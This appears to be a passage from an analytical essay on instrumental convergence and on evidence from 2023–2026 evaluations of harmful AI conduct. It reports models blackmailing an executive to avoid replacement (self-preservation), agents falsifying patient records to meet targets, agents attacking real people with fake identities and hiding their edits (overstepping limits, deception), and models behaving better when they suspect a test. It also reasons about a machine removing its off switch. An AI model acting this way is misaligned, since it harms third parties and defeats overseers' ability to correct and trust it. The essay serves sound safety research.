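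Bostrom's 32 paperclips are a partial answer. Someone with a million dollars could pay the shop to stay open in case of a power cut, which might raise the chance of getting the gum from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent. Nobody does this, because everybody has other uses for their money and time. An agent with only one goal and no deadline has no such reason to stop, and by the strict standard applied to the council, any increase in the chance of success is a reason to continue. Sharadin is right about goals like his, which he wants to achieve immediately. The disagreement is mostly about whether machines, like people, will have other aims that compete for their time and resources.

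Sharadin also considers goals with no upper limit, such as calculating pi. More computers would always help a machine do this, but he notes that trying to seize vast resources is difficult and can go disastrously wrong, so the machine may get further by aiming lower. This is a reason for restraint, but it is weaker for machines that are more likely to succeed.

### May an agent just drop its goal?

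Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the ends they have. A machine that abandons the goal of making paperclips makes them until it gives up the goal, so it never fails to take the means to an end it has. Broome's ruler avoided irrationality in much the same way, by no longer intending to stay in power.

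This seems correct about what rationality *requires*, but Bostrom was mainly predicting what machines would do. A machine choosing between two buttons, one of which would erase its interest in paperclips tomorrow, still wants paperclips today. If it ranks the buttons by how many paperclips each will lead to, it will press the one that preserves its interest. Southan, Ward and Semler show that a machine which pressed the other button would not have been irrational, and perhaps some machines will do that. Relying on this would be risky, particularly since a machine that can lose its goals can also lose a harmless one.

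### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts much of this criticism and tries to identify which part of the argument still holds. He treats each position an agent could choose as a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if its set is larger. If the larger set contains the smaller one and extends beyond it in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will choose the position with the larger set.

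In real choices, each option usually closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that we then can't always rank the options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster is certain to be satisfied under the first option, but has only a 5/6 chance under the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it under the first option and a 1/2 chance under the second. Which option offers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, and we were trying to rank the options without relying on that.

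These complications matter less the closer an agent comes to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves nearly any goal better than any other position does, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose a machine values getting everything it wants at 1 and a failed attempt to seize control at 0. If it expects 0.9 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it expects 0.1, it should try at any chance above 10 per cent. Tarsney concludes that convergence is of little use for predicting what machines will do in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful agents can't come close to total control and trying is dangerous. It is much more useful for predicting what a machine with a good chance of success will do.

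This is a strong reply to the critics because it is consistent with their examples. Gallow's billionaire and Sharadin's seeker of vast resources hold back because of drawbacks and risks, and the reply is about a machine for which those are small. Gallow would object that we can't assume any drawback is small for a superintelligence, since a drawback is just something it doesn't want and we don't know what it wants. That objection is fair for Sia, but if a machine has a single narrow goal, we know at least that other people's suffering isn't a drawback for it.

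More power for the machine also needn't mean less for everyone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by suggesting them, which gives each absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly a loss for others. People would be unlikely to give way over the land they live on.

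### What would hold an indifferent machine back

Such a machine has a reason to spare people only if harming them would hinder its goals. While people can still switch it off, it could lose a great deal by provoking them, so it has to weigh any harm against that risk, as Caligula did with his subjects. But the same risk gives it a reason to get rid of the switch, and once it has done so, it no longer has a reason to leave people alone.

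A machine that trades with people has reason not to harm them as long as it gets more from their work than it would from the space and energy they use. It also has reason to keep their trust while it expects to trade with them again. This restraint ends once it can do the work itself with fewer resources. Bostrom warns that the change could be sudden. A machine whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi would turn on people as soon as it expected destroying them to produce more decimals, even if it had cooperated for years, so its cooperation would not have been evidence that people were safe.

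Bostrom also describes a kind of restraint that could last longer. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its promises may miss out on good deals. It would then have a reason to make promise-keeping one of its final goals, and to let others inspect it and confirm the change. Gauthier wanted people to become constrained maximisers for much the same reason, but people can't open their characters to inspection. If the change is genuine, the machine will keep its promises even after it no longer needs anyone. People would have to obtain the promise while they still had something to offer, and they would have to be able to tell a real change from a faked one, because a machine that could fake the change would have no reason to make it.

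A machine might also be unsure whether anyone is watching it. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that a superintelligence may think it quite possible that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could give it further instrumental reasons, depending on its guesses about the simulation. Suppose the reachable universe is worth 1,000,000 to the machine and the Earth is worth 1. If it sees a two-in-a-million chance that someone able to take everything away from it will do so because it harms people, it loses 2 in expectation and gains 1 by harming them, so it should leave the Earth alone.

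In this case the calculation favours sparing the weak, because the agent has so much to lose and they have so little that it needs. But the argument works only if the machine thinks a watcher is more likely to punish cruelty than mercy, and it may have no evidence either way. If it thinks both are equally likely, they cancel out. The Earth is also worth far more than 1 to a machine that has nowhere else to start. A machine that became sure it was alone would no longer have this reason for restraint. Bostrom says only that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the question in ways nobody yet fully understands.

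### Habits and spite

All this assumes a machine that calculates, but training can also leave a machine with habits that serve no plan. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value keys for themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. When researchers put it somewhere new, it kept chopping as fast as it could until no trees were left.

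He thinks more capable systems, with broader training, are less likely to make such mistakes, and no known case comes close to a catastrophe. If a powerful machine did have a harmful habit, though, it might not stop when the harm set back its own goals. A calculating machine stops felling trees when felling them no longer serves its goal, but one that fells them out of habit may carry on, as Piso did with the execution he had ordered. Habits can also protect people. A machine that has learned not to lie or steal may still refuse when it could get away with it, whereas Bostrom's calculator of pi would not refuse.

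In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton define spite as wanting to frustrate what others want for its own sake, at least in some circumstances. They consider it worth preventing even if people fail to give machines the goals they intended. In the land example, a spiteful machine gives other people's losses a negative weight, say −0.001. Suppose a plot of land is useless to the machine, and seizing it would lower the machine's utility by 0.01. An indifferent machine would leave the plot alone, but a spiteful one would gain 50 × 0.001 − 0.01 = 0.04 by ruining the plot's owners.

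Spite can arise in a machine without anyone designing it. If designers train two machines against each other and reward each for the difference between their scores, a move that lowers a machine's own score by 1 and its opponent's by 5 earns it a reward of 4. The machine may only be using the harm to win, like the players who burned other people's money to improve their rank. But a habit of hurting opponents could outlast the contest that rewarded it, just as the taste for keys outlasted the need to open chests. Rewarding each machine for its own score would remove that incentive, though a machine trained this way could still be indifferent to the other's fate.

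## What AI systems have done when harm would serve their goal, 2023-2026

The argument about by-product harm mostly concerned imaginary machines. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a standard test of 134 text games in which an AI system reads a scene and chooses what its character does next. Each choice is labelled with the points it earns, the power it brings and the harm it does, so researchers can check whether a system that learns to win also learns to do harm. Later tests gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, jobs in fictional offices and hospitals where breaking the rules would help them succeed. Some models targeted real people during a British government test in July 2026.

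### Points and harm in text games

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, measured how scoring points relates to doing harm in ten of the games. They trained an agent on each game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and rewarded it only for points. They also tested a version trained with an "artificial conscience", which penalises any choice that looks harmful. In a third version, they left the trained agent unchanged but combined its preferences with those of a separate program that recognises a particular kind of harm, such as killing. The harm and power scores below are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

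| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Half steered away from harm | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Wholly steered away from harm | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

Learning to score well raised violations such as lying, stealing and killing by 62 per cent. Since the training rewarded only points, the extra harm probably either helped the agent score or was a by-product of scoring. Some of the increase may reflect longer games, because the benchmark adds up violations over a whole playthrough and a good player may get further.

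But most of the extra harm barely raised the agent's score. With the conscience, the agent did about nine-tenths less of it and lost only 2 of its 29.7 percentage points. An agent that wants only points still has a reason to do harm to gain those 2. An agent would give them up if it minded each unit of violations as much as losing 0.04 of a percentage point, because avoiding a unit loses it an average of 2/56 of a point, which is a little less than 0.04.

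Half steering reduced violations by only another 6 and the agent's score by 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the methods differ and each steered agent was avoiding only one kind of harm. Steering an agent away from killing could also make it lie more, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in the games.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an executive in a simulated company to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch and colleagues then tested 16 models in similar scenarios for a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. They found blackmail rates as high as 96 per cent, according to Hryszko's *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (2026).

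Blackmail is normally a means to some further goal. The researchers varied what was at stake to test whether the models would blackmail without anything to gain. Some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have the same goals. An agent that cared only about its goals should not object to a successor that would achieve them equally well. Hryszko concludes that the models were responding to a threat to themselves rather than to their goals. Alternatively, the models might have doubted that the successor would share their goals, or they might have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine that resists being shut down.

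A related study by Gomez, which Hryszko also describes, tested ten models. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, used sensitive information to pressure people even without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy. The usual explanation, that models resort to blackmail because of such conflicts or threats, is therefore incomplete for at least those two.

Gomez also gave the models a harmless alternative, a channel outside the company's chain of command through which they could raise their concerns. Blackmail fell from 38.7 per cent of trials to 1.2 per cent. This is good evidence that most of the blackmail was a means to something else, because an agent that wanted the executive to suffer would have had no use for the channel. But the channel also reminded the models that somebody might be watching, which may explain part of the fall.

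Hryszko ran 3,000 trials on four models, keeping the goals, tasks and rules the same and changing only how the instructions described the relationship between the model and the people it worked with. The new wording cut coercion by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent of trials. The other three models coerced too rarely to show such an effect. When Gemini had no space to write out its reasoning first, the new wording reduced coercion by only about 7 percentage points.

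An agent that was only working out how to reach its goal seems to have little reason to respond so strongly to friendlier wording. The wording may have changed what the model expected people to do. If it didn't, the model's choice depended partly on what sort of relationship it seemed to be in. That can protect people whom pure calculation would not, but it can also leave them unprotected when the wording is cold.

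### Targets that honest work can't reach

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in situations more ordinary than blackmail. In one of its 40 scenarios, a model recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory result of 10.5 when the limit is 10.0. The model can invite the 30 eligible patients and miss the target, or it can alter the records. One model treated the 25 results as probable data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them all.

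The false records were a means of reaching the target, while any injury to patients who should not have joined the trial would be a by-product.

Each scenario has one version in which the instructions demand the result and another in which they only mention that a good result matters. Across the 12 models, four AI judges found deliberate violations in 34 per cent of runs with the demand and 29 per cent without it, counting only the scenarios that a model completed in both versions. So the models were not mainly obeying an order to succeed by any means. Both versions include a target, so the comparison doesn't measure how often models would falsify records without one. In a low-pressure example from *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), the agent noticed that it couldn't finish its task without breaking a safety rule, and refused.

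Li and colleagues later showed each model its own runs and asked it to judge them. The models condemned 247 of their 298 violations, or 83 per cent. Fraud is easier to notice when someone presents the record and asks about ethics than in the middle of a long task. Still, the models committed violations that they later condemned, which weakens the reassurance that Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer.

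Small changes in setting made a large difference here too. Models manipulated data in 67 per cent of runs when preparing it for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing very similar data for a grant renewal. They may have expected a funding agency to check more carefully, which would be an instrumental reason for restraint, or learned different habits for the two kinds of document.

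Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 63 per cent. With only 40 scenarios, Claude's true rate could be as high as about 9 per cent, but the gap between the two models is far too large to be chance. Claude missed targets that it could have met by cheating, so its restraint didn't come from the target. It most likely came from training. Some newer models were less restrained than their predecessors. From one version to the next, the violation rate rose from 6 to 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT and from 40 to 63 per cent for Grok. It fell in only five of the nine model families that Li and colleagues compared.

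### Hostile aims after narrow training

Training can also make a model hostile in ways that serve no goal anyone gave it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, expressed hostile aims when asked about unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, because the same training worsens a model's answers to some questions more than to others.

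If these models want people to suffer, they are agents like Caligula, but they may only be playing a character. Language models learn from human writing, including many stories about treacherous machines, and a model that learns to slip faults into people's code may go on to act like a character who would do that.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The training therefore seems to bring out something already there. This is consistent with the idea of a character, but also with dormant hostility.

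Two other results that Hryszko describes support the view that a harmful model is playing a character rather than acting on a settled desire to hurt people. Lu and colleagues studied how three open models represent 275 types of character and found a pattern of activity that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. The pattern exists even before developers train the model for that role. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat in programming exercises and had then begun to fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research. Adding a single line that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced this other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. A settled desire to hurt people shouldn't depend on such a line, but the character a model plays could, because someone who bends the rules of an exercise with permission isn't a villain.

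Hostile answers can't settle whether a model has harmful impulses, because the model gives up nothing to produce them. In the laboratory, people with a taste for cruelty did dull work for the chance to blast a stranger with noise. An equivalent test would check whether a model gives up success at its own task to hurt somebody.

A model that plays a villain while it has access to a hospital's computers can do as much damage as one that intends harm. The difference matters more to whoever has to stop the model than to the victims, because a change of instructions may be enough to stop one that is only playing a character.

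### Attacks on real people in 2026

The most striking evidence about recent models comes from an accident during a hacking exercise in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs used its Claude Mythos 5 model, which was tested 43 times. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested 35 times.

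In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

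AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task, and called the deception a by-product. The deception was instrumental in the stricter sense, because the plan would have failed if nobody had been deceived. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, much as Cleon believed that only a massacre would keep the allies quiet. In others, it had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still attacked outsiders. That is what we would expect from an agent that doesn't mind which means it uses, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that it preferred harmful ones.

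Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about reckless acts by early versions of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its findings, reports that the company was "fairly confident" the model was trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals.

Harming people is less bad if the agent thinks they are simulated than if it knows they are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to test this excuse. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. The belief that nobody was real seems to have been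 partly a rationalisation, like the data entry errors in the clinical trial.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models had a better excuse. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Such behaviour therefore seems rare, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic cited the incidents in September 2026 when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for its next models.

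### When a model suspects a test

Newer models have behaved better in the same exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models realise someone is testing them.

The second explanation has become harder to dismiss. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation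 awareness* (2026), Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, and the model may simply have taken the line to mean that cheating wasn't wanted. But the result would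 also fit an agent that restrains itself only when it is being watched.

To see how badly this could mislead, suppose that a model is convinced it is being tested in 96 of every 100 test runs. It does harm in 1 per cent of those runs, and in 30 per cent of the runs it takes to be real. The testers will observe harm in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 2.2%

of runs, and may release a model that does harm nearly 30 per cent of the time in ordinary use. These numbers are invented, but Lynch and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The models in their study blackmailed the executive more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real.

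Testers can also overestimate what a model would do to people it knew to be real, because a model that thinks it is in a game may attack people in the belief that nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such attacks as important evidence of a failure. That seems right, at least for models like Mythos 5, which could correctly say who would get hurt and still attack.
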